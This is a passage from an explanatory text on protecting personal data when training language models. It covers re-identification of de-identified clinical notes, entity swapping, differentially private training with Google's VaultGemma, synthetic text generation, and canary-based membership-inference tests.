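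Software can also replace too much. If it mistakes "Parkinson" for a patient's name, a note about Parkinson's disease may become one about Moreno's disease. A placeholder would at least make the mistake visible.

### Identifying a patient from ordinary facts

All three versions still describe a 43-year-old beekeeper who fainted after a sting and lost eleven of her fourteen hives. Anyone who has read the magazine profile, which gives the same number of hives, can identify her. The false village in the third version might slow a stranger down, but a neighbour who remembers the ambulance would still recognise her.

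None of these facts is secret, and most are shared by many people, but together they identify her. Suppose the hospital serves 500,000 people and one in 5,000 keeps bees, so there are 100 beekeepers. If one person in 60 is 43 years old, one or two of the beekeepers are probably that age. She is probably the only one of them who has had a severe reaction to a sting, even though beekeepers get stung more often than other people. A doctor's note may contain dozens of such facts, so nearly every long note is unique. To identify the patient, an attacker needs only a few facts that also appear somewhere else.

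In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on text. They used MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions that each describe a patient, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model split every record into single facts, and a simulated attacker received three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded. For example, "Auscultation of the lungs does not reveal any significant abnormalities" became a sentence about a thorough examination that found no notable issues.

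Search software then compared each of the three facts with the facts in all the sanitised records, by meaning instead of shared words. The attacker chose the record that was the best match for the most facts. Finally, a language model scored how much of the original record's information the attacker could find in the chosen one.

The table gives the results for Microsoft's Azure tool, which replaces names, addresses and other identifiers with asterisks.

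| Measure | MedQA, untouched | MedQA, after Azure | WildChat, untouched | WildChat, after Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker found the right record | 92% | 79% | 97% | 82% |
| Information still available to the attacker | 85% | 74% | 85% | 74% |

The tool made surprisingly little difference. On their own, the three facts the attacker started with revealed only 20 per cent of the information in MedQA and 35 per cent in WildChat.

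Clinical details were especially useful to the attacker after Azure had processed the MedQA records. With the first three facts of a record, which usually include age, sex and main complaint, the attacker found the right record 62 per cent of the time. With the last three, which are more often things like laboratory results, the figure was 82 per cent. In untouched records, it made almost no difference which facts the attacker had. Azure had partly hidden the details that look like identifiers and left the others in place.

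Xin and colleagues also show why developers can miss this. A common privacy test, which compares the wording of records, hardly measured privacy at all when applied to the MedQA records. On a scale where 1 means complete privacy, it gave the sanitised records 0.73, which sounds fairly safe, but it gave the untouched records 0.71.

The 74 per cent figure depends on how the experiment was set up. The patients in MedQA are exam examples, which rarely have names, so the tool had little to remove and the experiment was a weak test of how well it finds names in hospital notes. The attacker also knew three facts that certainly came from a record in the collection, whereas a real attacker might have a wrong fact or not know whether the person was in the collection. On the other hand, Xin and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, and a cleverer one could do better. Whatever the exact percentage,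 the main result is convincing because removing identifiers leaves most of the text, which can be enough to find the person.

It also shows how far apart the legal standards are. Safe Harbor doesn't list symptoms or laboratory results among the details to remove, so a hospital could satisfy it with records that are about as easy to match as these. The same records would fail the European draft's linkage criterion if the recipient was reasonably likely to have the outside facts. An American expert assessing the risk should reach a similar conclusion.

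Xin and colleagues gave their attacker direct access to the sanitised records. Someone who can only query a model trained on such notes would first have to extract a note, which is harder. But the same outside facts could help that person too, as they did with the biographies in the *Hubble* experiments.

### What clinical models lose

For many medical tasks, de-identification reduces accuracy very little. Obeid and colleagues (2019) trained models to recognise altered mental states in 1,113 notes from an emergency department, once on the original notes and once on copies in which software had replaced the identifiers. The best models were right 95 per cent of the time in both cases. This isn't very surprising, since the software replaced fewer than two tokens per note on average, and a patient's name doesn't indicate whether he is confused.

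Vakili and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison using Swedish patient records. They continued pretraining a BERT model on a very large collection of records, either with surrogates in place of the identifiers the software had detected or with every sentence containing a detected identifier removed. Neither version noticeably harmed performance on six clinical tasks.

Removing sentences did much more damage when Berg and colleagues (2020) de-identified the smaller, labelled collections used to teach models to find terms such as diagnoses and drugs in Swedish notes. Surrogates had little effect there. Removing sentences probably did more harm because a small labelled collection may not contain many other sentences about the same disease, as a huge pretraining collection does. Berg and colleagues also found that detectors with low precision, which wrongly mark many harmless words as identifiers,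 caused substantial harm. A hospital that makes its detector more cautious may therefore lose medical terms from its notes.

In their survey, *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, Saha and Sinha (2025) similarly conclude that preparing the data in such ways usually leaves a model's overall performance intact but does not guarantee privacy. Zhang and colleagues report that their model, fine-tuned on calls with placeholders, performed comparably to commercial language models on four tasks. Because they compared it with other companies' models, this result doesn't show how much the placeholders reduced its performance.

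The losses are easier to see in tasks that need the missing details, such as de-identification itself. Alsentzer and colleagues (2019) trained BERT further on about two million notes from a Boston hospital, with placeholders in place of identifiers. Its score on a test of medical reasoning rose from 77.6 to 80.8. On a test of finding names and other identifiers in notes where realistic substitutes had replaced the real ones, its score fell from 93.9 to 91.5, although it barely changed on a newer test of the same kind. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute the drop to the placeholders, which meant the model saw few normal names in medical text. This explanation is plausible, but they had no model trained on the original notes for comparison.

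Dates matter when a model has to work out the order of events or the time between them. Marta Keller fainted two days before she came to hospital, and a doctor would consider that interval when deciding how long to observe her. Deleting the dates removes the interval. The placeholders DATE-1 and DATE-2 show that the two dates differ, but not which came first. The surrogates in the example move both dates forward by 49 days, so they are still two days apart. If the hospital moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, a model can still learn how quickly a drug works or how long a recovery takes.

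A model trained on notes with shifted dates can't learn much about the seasons, because one patient's dates may move by 200 days and another's by a different amount. The notes might put bee stings in January and flu in July. Replacing real places with false ones makes it harder to learn that a tick-borne disease is common in one valley and almost unknown in the next. Names matter less to medicine, but a note about a mother and daughter with the same inherited disease becomes confusing if the software gives both the same placeholder.

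A good average score on finding diagnoses would not show any of this. A hospital that wants a model to summarise a long illness should test whether the model can put events in order and calculate the time between them. A hospital that wants to track an outbreak needs true dates and places, and may have to strictly control access to them instead of de-identifying them.

### Swapping details between texts

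In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) replace the named entities in a text with ones from other texts in the corpus, rather than with invented ones. Named entities are the specific people, organisations, places, dates and events that a text mentions. The method resembles the way census officials used to exchange the locations of similar households.

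Greve and Sablica wanted to stop language models recognising companies in transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. A model that recognises the company may draw on later events covered in its training data when a researcher asks it for a forecast. One example is a 2015 call by the chip maker AMD. Even after the names of the company and its managers were removed, many language models could still identify AMD from the mention of a "Financial Analyst Day" on 6 May in New York.

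Their software cuts each transcript into passages and uses embeddings to group passages with similar meanings. It then picks two passages from the same group but different companies, and swaps some kinds of detail between them. For example, the AMD passage might keep its Financial Analyst Day but receive "late March" and "Texas" from another company. In their test, swapping made it significantly harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the companies.

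Swapping leaves each date and place exactly as frequent in the corpus as before. Details that are moved together keep their relations to each other, so "late March" still appears with "Texas", and the same is true of details that are left in place. But swapping breaks the relations between the moved details and the ones left in place. For example, Financial Analyst Days usually take place around May or June in cities like New York, and this pattern is less clear in the swapped corpus.

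In medical notes, that broken relation could be the one that matters. If a note about malaria swaps place names with a note about another fever, a trip to Ghana may become a trip to Norway. Both places still appear in the corpus, but a model trained on it learns a false connection between malaria and Norway. Grouping similar passages makes such swaps less absurd, but doctors need the travel history to tell similar illnesses apart. Swapping details one passage at a time can also make a note contradict itself, if the admission date changes and the discharge date in a later passage doesn't.

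Greve and Sablica let the user choose how much to swap by weighing risk against utility, as statistical offices do. They estimate risk from the number of passages whose combination of entities would be unique in a much larger population. They measure utility by checking how well the embeddings of the swapped passages fit the pattern of the original embeddings. This tests general usefulness, so a passage with the wrong country in it might pass easily.

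The method assumes that only combinations of named entities can reveal where a text comes from. Greve and Sablica consider this reasonable for earnings calls, where they think the risk from a speaker's style is negligible, but it is a poor assumption for patients. The software could replace the village and dates in Marta Keller's note with another patient's, but it would leave in the eleven lost hives, which could also identify her.

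## Training with differential privacy: VaultGemma

De-identification software misses Marta Keller's eleven lost hives because its designers have to specify in advance which details could identify someone. Differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau adopted for its 2020 tables, doesn't depend on such a list. When used in training, it leaves the text as it is and limits how much any one piece of it can change the model, whatever that piece contains. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model that it had trained this way from the start.

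### How private training works

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of a model's weights, that shows how to change the weights so that the model predicts a text better. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a little in that direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so a large effect on the model.

DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, meaning it shrinks the gradient to a fixed length if it is longer. For example, in a model with two weights, the gradient (3, 4) has a length of 5, so with a limit of 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5 and stays the same. DP-SGD then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total, divides by the number of examples and updates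 the weights.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the total by at most 1, just as one resident changes a population count by at most 1. The noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

Large batches help because the noise doesn't grow with the number of examples. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.614 for Google's model. If a model has a billion weights and noise of that size is added to each, the noise vector has a length of about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,400.

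| Examples in the batch | Greatest possible length of the summed gradients | Length of the noise | Noise as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19,400 | 1,940% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 19,400 | 39% |
| 518,000 | 518,000 | 19,400 | 4% |

With a batch of 1,000 examples, the noise is at least nineteen times as large as the largest combined gradient they could produce, while with 518,000 it is small compared with that maximum. The actual ratio of noise to gradient is higher in both cases, because gradients from different texts partly cancel out. Larger batches also use each example more often, which weakens privacy somewhat, so at some point the developer has to add more noise to keep the same guarantee.

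Every update reveals a little about the examples in it, and the developer has to calculate the total privacy loss over the whole training run. Adding up the epsilons of 100,000 updates would greatly overstate it. Privacy accounting software calculates a much lower total, partly because the training program chooses each batch at random. VaultGemma's corpus contained about 13 billion text sequences, each with a roughly 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch. A particular sequence was therefore used in only about four updates, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

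### Adding noise to the words

A developer could instead add noise to the words and then train in the ordinary way. One method turns each word into an embedding, adds noise to the embedding and replaces the word with the one nearest to the result. "Honey" might become "syrup" with a little noise and "carpet" with a lot. The guarantee covers one word at a time and is weaker for pairs of words with very different meanings. To get a guarantee for a whole text, the developer has to add up the epsilons of all its words.

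*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can undo such changes. The attacker knows which method the developer used and alters three similar texts in the same way. The attacker then shows a language model these texts, before and after the change, and asks it to restore the target text. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on posts from a mental health forum, which averaged about 305 words. Similarity measures how close a text's meaning is to that of the original, and a score of 1 means the two meanings are the same.

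| Epsilon per word | Epsilon per post | Similarity after adding noise | Similarity after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3,049 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 6,098 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The model recovered some of the meaning at every noise level but did not come close to restoring the posts word for word. With little noise, enough correct words remained for it to guess the others. With a lot of noise, it often wrote a fluent story based on the wrong words.

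The effect on privacy was mixed. In one test on emails from the energy company Enron, software that recognises authors by their style identified 12 per cent after the noise was added and 23 per cent after the attack. For restaurant and shop reviews with the strongest noise, an attacker who had trained the software on similarly treated texts identified 74 per cent of authors before the language model rewrote the reviews and 26 per cent afterwards. The model had probably replaced the authors' style with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could rewrite texts this way themselves after adding noise, as extra protection.

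These attacks don't break the mathematical guarantee, which holds whatever anyone later does with the altered text. But with an epsilon in the thousands, the guarantee provides practically no protection. The altered posts would also make poor training data. Their average perplexity under GPT-2 was about 1,800 to 3,100, so a model trained on them would learn badly broken English. DP-SGD avoids this because the model still trains on normal sentences.

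### VaultGemma's guarantee and scores

VaultGemma has one billion parameters. Google trained it on the same text as the largest Gemma 2 model, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, from which it had already filtered some personal information. Google cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, and used about 518,000 sequences in each of the 100,000 updates. Shorter sequences take less computation, which made such large batches practical.

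The guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence. Someone who thought it equally likely that a sequence was or wasn't in the corpus could be at most about 88 per cent sure after examining the model. The definition also allows a small probability, called delta, on top of the limit set by epsilon. Here delta is at most 0.00000000011, or about one in nine billion.

To test for memorisation, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 with the original. They counted a match if at most a tenth of the tokens differed. VaultGemma produced no matches, while all the ordinary Gemma models they tested produced some. Newer Gemma models memorise less than older ones because Google improved its training methods, but VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older methods, so those improvements can't explain the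 result.

Finding nothing in a million samples doesn't prove that the model memorised nothing. If the true rate were three in a million, a test of this size would still find no matches about one time in twenty. The test also used only one kind of prompt. However, the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the kind of attack, so the guarantee and the test support each other.

The scores clearly show that training with differential privacy reduces performance. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and SIQA covers social situations.

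| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is a fair rough summary, though VaultGemma does clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag and better on TriviaQA. VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, the test that depends most on remembering particular facts. The two models are close on SIQA, but guessing would score about 33 there.

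Privacy accounts for only part of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different mixture of training data. The smallest Gemma 2 model shares VaultGemma's data mixture but has twice as many parameters. A proper control would be a model with VaultGemma's design and data, trained without clipping or noise. Google could train one, probably for less than VaultGemma cost, but no such model is available.

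### What more data or computation would buy

Before training VaultGemma, Google's researchers worked out how differentially private models improve with size, data and computation. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict the loss for other combinations of size and noise.

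They found that a private model should be much smaller than an ordinary one and train on much more text. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model would have about 100 million parameters, and the best ordinary one about 10 billion. To make the best use of a given amount of computation, an ordinary model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, while a private model with an epsilon between 1 and 10 usually needs between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter.

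Beyond a certain point, more computation barely lowers the loss. If 100 million people each contribute one sequence and epsilon is 1, that point is about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. To lower the loss much further, the developer needs data from more people or a larger epsilon. With more people, each person's text is a smaller share of the data, so the program selects it less often and can add less noise for the same guarantee. But adding data without adding computation also has diminishing returns, because the batches stay the same size.

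McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a billion-parameter model with differential privacy could take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Without differential privacy, a developer with roughly twice as many examples could train a model with about 20 billion parameters. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which is too weak a guarantee to offer meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best balance between model size and training text is closer to the balance at an epsilon of 1 than to the balance in ordinary training.

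An updated version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1 per cent. But loss measures only how well a model fits text on average, and two models with the same loss may have learned different facts.

VaultGemma was the largest open model with fully private pretraining when Google released it, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk given in June 2026, presented the software behind VaultGemma as a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. If the model memorised the beekeeper's telephone number during ordinary pretraining, private fine-tuning won't remove it.

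### What counts as one unit

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a work. The team split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. If the magazine's profile of the beekeeper fills two sequences, the epsilon of 2 applies to each sequence but not to the profile as a whole.

The standard rule for extending the guarantee to several sequences multiplies epsilon by the number of sequences. For two sequences, epsilon is 4, and the limit on an attacker's certainty rises from 88 per cent to 98 per cent. Repeated sequences count separately, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. Seven copies of a sequence have an epsilon of 14, which allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of more than a million. Delta grows even faster. It exceeds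 1 from twelve sequences on, where the rule no longer guarantees anything, and a novel of 100,000 words fills more than 130 sequences.

This rule describes the worst case. Different sequences from one novel rarely appear in the same batch, so a calculation designed for VaultGemma's training would give a stronger guarantee, but Google's figures cover only single sequences. The memorisation test also found no memorised text, even though the corpus contained repeated documents. A short article with a few copies is therefore probably much better protected than the rule suggests, but nobody has calculated by how much.

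In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally learn one that occurs in many. This guarantee works well for a secret that someone posted once by mistake. It gives the beekeeper little protection if twenty local websites list her telephone number, because private training then treats the number much like any other widely reported fact.

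Removing duplicates first would bring the protection closer to the reported guarantee, but would miss articles that give the number in different words. Where developers know who wrote each text, as with emails or chat histories, Sinha and McKenna recommend making the person the privacy unit, so that training limits the combined effect of everything one person wrote. Nobody can do this reliably for web pages, because they aren't labelled with the people they describe. Even for emails, a guarantee for each writer wouldn't cover a patient whom five relatives discuss in their own messages.

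### What the guarantee means for copyright

Differential privacy strongly protects a short work that occurs once in the corpus. Suppose a poem appears in a single sequence, and a model that never saw it would have practically no chance of writing the same poem. The guarantee then limits the chance that anyone can extract the poem from VaultGemma to about one in nine billion. This limit holds however many prompts they try, and even if they have the weights, as long as they aren't working from another copy of the poem. Across 13 billion sequences, that still allows about one such leak, but a court applying a functional test would hardly call extraction straightforward. No other change to training described so far offers such a limit.

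Like deduplication, the guarantee helps least with famous works. Each copy of a song's lyrics counts as a separate sequence, and a popular novel appears in many sequences because it is long and often quoted. VaultGemma may not have memorised such works, but the guarantee can't establish this, and their owners could still test the model. In a footnote to its memorisation results, Google denies implying that a model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI on this point.

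The guarantee does nothing about the copies a developer makes before and during training, which still need a legal basis.

Differential privacy can also remove facts that copyright allows a developer to keep, because it limits what a model learns from a single sequence, whether wording or fact. If only one article reports that a beekeeper lost eleven hives, the model should learn neither the sentence nor the number, whereas replacing the article with a paraphrase could have kept the number.

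### Missing and invented facts

A model that hasn't learned a fact may leave it out or invent something in its place. Ramesh and colleagues studied this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data ended in 2020. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles created after that, 124 about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 others. The model then wrote articles from their titles alone. A second language model split each result into claims and checked them against the real article.

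| Fine-tuning | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 16 raised it by 0.9. At an epsilon of 8, the model did slightly worse than without fine-tuning, though that difference may be due to chance. On the science articles, whose subjects were already partly covered in GPT-J's training data, private fine-tuning kept more than a third of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

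Five computer science students checked some of the AI articles by hand. Among the better ones, the real Wikipedia article supported 54 per cent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 per cent of the claims from the private model with an epsilon of 16. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the ordinary model correctly described it as an AI model but got its use wrong. The private models described a video game, and one repeatedly mentioned two types of enemies.

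The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the noise. The private models trained in batches of 4,096 and the ordinary one in batches of 8, so the private models received several hundred times fewer updates for each pass through the data. Private training needs large batches, but an ordinary model trained with equally large batches would have shown how much harm comes from the noise and how much from the smaller number of updates. A collection of about 20,000 articles is also small for private training.

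These errors matter because perplexity, the usual measure, doesn't reveal them. The private models often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary model's, so it looked more fluent even though it contained fewer correct claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens. On new topics, it also changes which tokens are most likely, so the model is more likely to produce false names and dates. An invented fact about a real person can also create a legal problem, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

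Private fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-J's accuracy on material from its original training data. On Wikipedia articles from that data, 29.7 per cent of claims were correct before fine-tuning and 30.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, the figure was 29.5 per cent at an epsilon of 16 and 30.6 per cent at an epsilon of 8. A developer can therefore pretrain a model on lawful public text and privately fine-tune it on a smaller private collection without losing its general knowledge, but the model may learn few new facts from the private collection.

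Private pretraining had a larger effect. On the new science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 and 50.3 per cent for the Gemma 2 model that shares VaultGemma's data mixture. VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles, but on average it did no better than GPT-2, which scored 39.1 per cent and dates from 2019, before any of the articles existed. On the AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2 per cent and GPT-2 scored 27.7 per cent, perhaps because many more websites discuss ChatGPT than follicular drug delivery.

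Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact has to recur for a model to learn it. They invented countries and capitals and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times. A GPT-2 model that started from random weights learned none at an epsilon of 108 or below.

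These thresholds don't apply directly to larger models. VaultGemma has an epsilon of 2 and still answers some trivia questions, because it trained on far more text in much larger batches. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, but it supports Google's description of the guarantee and shows that "many sequences" can mean hundreds. A disease that ten articles describe may be too rare for a private model to learn about, even though nothing in those articles is secret.

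### Who loses most

Private training is likely to reduce accuracy most for people whose text is unusual. The model predicts their text badly at first, so their examples produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks most. The batch also contains fewer similar examples to outweigh the noise. In 2019 Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy most for groups with little data, and Ramesh and colleagues cite later studies that found it made language models less fair too.

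VaultGemma's published scores are averages over whole tests, so readers can't tell from them whether it does worse on African American English, for example, than on newspaper English. Google could check this by comparing how much private training raises the loss for different dialects, subjects and languages. Adding more text might not help a small group, because the group's share of each batch stays the same if the rest of the corpus grows as fast. A developer could give the group's text more weight by repeating it, but each repetition would weaken the privacy guarantee for the people who wrote it.

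## Replacing private records with synthetic ones: a comparison of methods

Training with differential privacy gives a hospital one protected model. If the hospital instead uses differential privacy to generate synthetic notes, researchers can read them, check them for errors and train as many models on them as they like. Donald Rubin proposed synthetic records for statistical offices in 1993, and language models can now write them as ordinary prose. But Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that many people wrongly assume synthetic text is private by nature, when a generator can memorise real records and write near-copies of them.

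### Three ways to make substitute records

The simplest method is to have a language model rewrite each note. Marta Keller's note would then describe a similar patient with another name and village. The model may keep any detail of the original, so there is no mathematical limit on what the rewrite reveals about her. A developer can get such a limit by adding noise to each text separately, but Mattern, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing*, point out that this takes so much noise that the language often becomes incoherent.

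Another method is to train a generator with differential privacy and then use it to write new texts. In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 1.9 million Yelp reviews using DP-SGD, the method behind VaultGemma. They labeled each review with the business type and star rating, placed before the text. After training, they gave the models only the labels, and the models wrote reviews to match. The guarantee, an epsilon of 4 for each real review, also covers everything the models write. No synthetic review corresponds to a particular real one, whereas a hospital that rewrites notes one by one can link each rewrite to its patient if it keeps the originals.

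For simple tasks, the synthetic reviews were nearly as useful as real ones. A classifier predicted star ratings with 73.3 per cent accuracy when trained on real reviews, 70.9 per cent when trained on text from an ordinary generator, and 69.4 per cent when trained on text from the private one. Synthetic text was a poorer substitute in a test on a million pieces of customer feedback that Microsoft had collected. For an attribute with 45 possible values, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent with real feedback to 55.8 per cent with ordinary synthetic text and 53.6 per cent with private synthetic text. Most of that loss came from replacing real text with synthetic text, and privacy protection accounted for only about two points of it.

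The privacy protection reduced mentions of rare subjects much more. Yue and colleagues added 100 differently worded reviews to the training data, each mentioning beautiful Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant. The ordinary generator then mentioned the paintings in 80 of its reviews and the private one in none. When they added 1,000 such reviews, the counts were 3,678 and 10.

Private Evolution requires no training and never gives real records to the public model that generates the synthetic ones. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text. A hospital would first use a public model to generate thousands of notes. For each real note, the hospital then gives one vote to the most similar synthetic note, as measured by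 their embeddings. It adds random noise to the vote counts, keeps the synthetic notes with the most votes, and uses the model to generate variations on them. It then repeats the vote with the new notes.

Private Evolution adds noise to vote counts, much as a census bureau adds noise to the counts in a table. Each real note has one vote per round, so adding or removing a note changes one count by 1, and the hospital adds up the privacy loss over all the rounds. Xie and colleagues used Private Evolution with GPT-2 to generate 100,000 Yelp reviews in 27 hours of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about 1,770 hours to train the same model privately and generate the reviews from it.

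However, Private Evolution can only select from text that the public model can write. Xie and colleagues tested this with abstracts of medical papers, by training a small BERT model on synthetic ones to predict the next word. At an epsilon of 1, the BERT model's accuracy was 28.9 per cent with abstracts from a privately trained GPT-2, 25.1 per cent with Private Evolution and the same GPT-2, and 30.1 per cent with Private Evolution and the stronger GPT-3.5. But abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote without any guidance from the real ones already gave 29.7 per cent, and selection raised this only to 30.4 even without noise. Nearly all of the useful content therefore came from GPT-3.5's earlier training, so a hospital with unusual patients would gain little from this method.

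Private training and Private Evolution both have a formal privacy guarantee, which ordinary rewriting lacks. Private prediction also has one. It puts real records into a model's prompts and adds the protection each time the model chooses a token. Amin, Bie and colleagues used it to produce thousands of texts for *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024). Ponomareva and colleagues note that its privacy loss grows with the amount of text generated, whereas a privately trained generator can write any amount without further loss.

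These guarantees, like VaultGemma's, usually don't cover all the data about one person, so a hospital has to either keep only one note per patient or calculate the combined privacy loss for all of a patient's notes.

### Detecting real records from synthetic text

Someone who has only the synthetic text can sometimes tell whether a particular record was in the generator's training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews and another on news articles, both without differential privacy. They added some test records, called canaries, to the training data 12 times each and left others out. Each model then generated as many texts as it had trained on.

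The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. If a canary's word pairs were more common there than in text from comparison models, the canary had probably been in the training data. This attack scored up to 0.74 for the film reviews and 0.68 for the news, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who could query the model itself scored at least 0.91. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model.

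The attack revealed whether a record was in the training data, but not what the record contained. When a 50-word canary had been in the training data, an average of 4.9 of its four-word sequences also appeared in the synthetic text, compared with 4.1 when it hadn't. For a letter from an HIV clinic, though, the fact that it was in the data is itself the private information.

Meeus and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the rest of the private dataset, the training procedure and the prompts, and who could train four comparison models. This is a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but few real attackers would have all of these advantages.

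Strange canaries were the easiest to detect by querying the model but the hardest to detect from its synthetic text. A model may memorise a string of random words, but it rarely writes anything like them when asked for a film review. A developer who tests synthetic text only with strange canaries will therefore underestimate the risk to ordinary records. For the same reason, very unusual records leave little trace in synthetic text even without differential privacy, which protects the patients they describe but makes the text less useful for studying those patients.

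### Six methods on the same records

These experiments used different data and measures, so they don't show which method a hospital should choose. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (October 2026), Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared six methods on the same corpus. They generated 5,000 patient records with Synthea, a program that simulates patients and their medical histories. Each record contains a name, address, social security number and date of birth, followed by lists of medical problems and medicines.

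They then made 100 canaries. Each copies the background, problems and medicines of one simulated patient but has a new identity and an invented drug at the end of the list. They split the canaries into five groups of 20 and inserted each one 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group. This added 2,340 records, so canaries made up almost a third of the training data.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in each of these ways:

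- directly on the records;
- after OpenAI's Privacy Filter had replaced names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders;
- with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8;
- with the Goldfish loss, leaving out a quarter of the tokens;
- on records that a language model had paraphrased with instructions to keep every medical fact;
- on records from "privacy-aware" rewriting, in which the model also had to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one.

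The table shows what the two kinds of rewriting did to one canary. Synthea adds numbers to its patients' names.

| Detail | Original | Plain rewriting | Privacy-aware rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Royce851 Keeling91 | Same | Avery Morgan |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1986 | Same | 22 June 1985 |
| Address | Juniper Hollow Road, Bedford | Same | Maple Street, Lowell |
| Problems | High blood pressure, tooth decay | Same | Same |
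| Ordinary medicines | Lisinopril, fluoride gel | Same | Same |
| Invented drug | Mabsartinib | Same | Imatinib |

Plain rewriting turned the lists into sentences and kept all the facts. Privacy-aware rewriting changed the patient's identity and replaced the invented drug with a real one, imatinib. This is an odd choice because imatinib treats leukaemia and a few other cancers, and this patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false connections between drugs and diseases.

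### Leakage

To measure leakage, Zhao and colleagues prompted each model with a canary's original record, stopping just before the invented drug's name. They then ranked that name among 6,301 invented names by the probability the model gave each one. Exposure is log₂(6,301/rank), which is 12.6 bits when the right name ranks first and averages about 1.4 bits when the ranking is random.

| Method | Exposure, Qwen | Exposure, gpt-oss | Right name first, Qwen | Right name first, gpt-oss |
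|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.2 | 11.0 | 86% | 73% |
| Identifier removal | 12.2 | 10.8 | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.4 | 8.9 | 53% | 37% |
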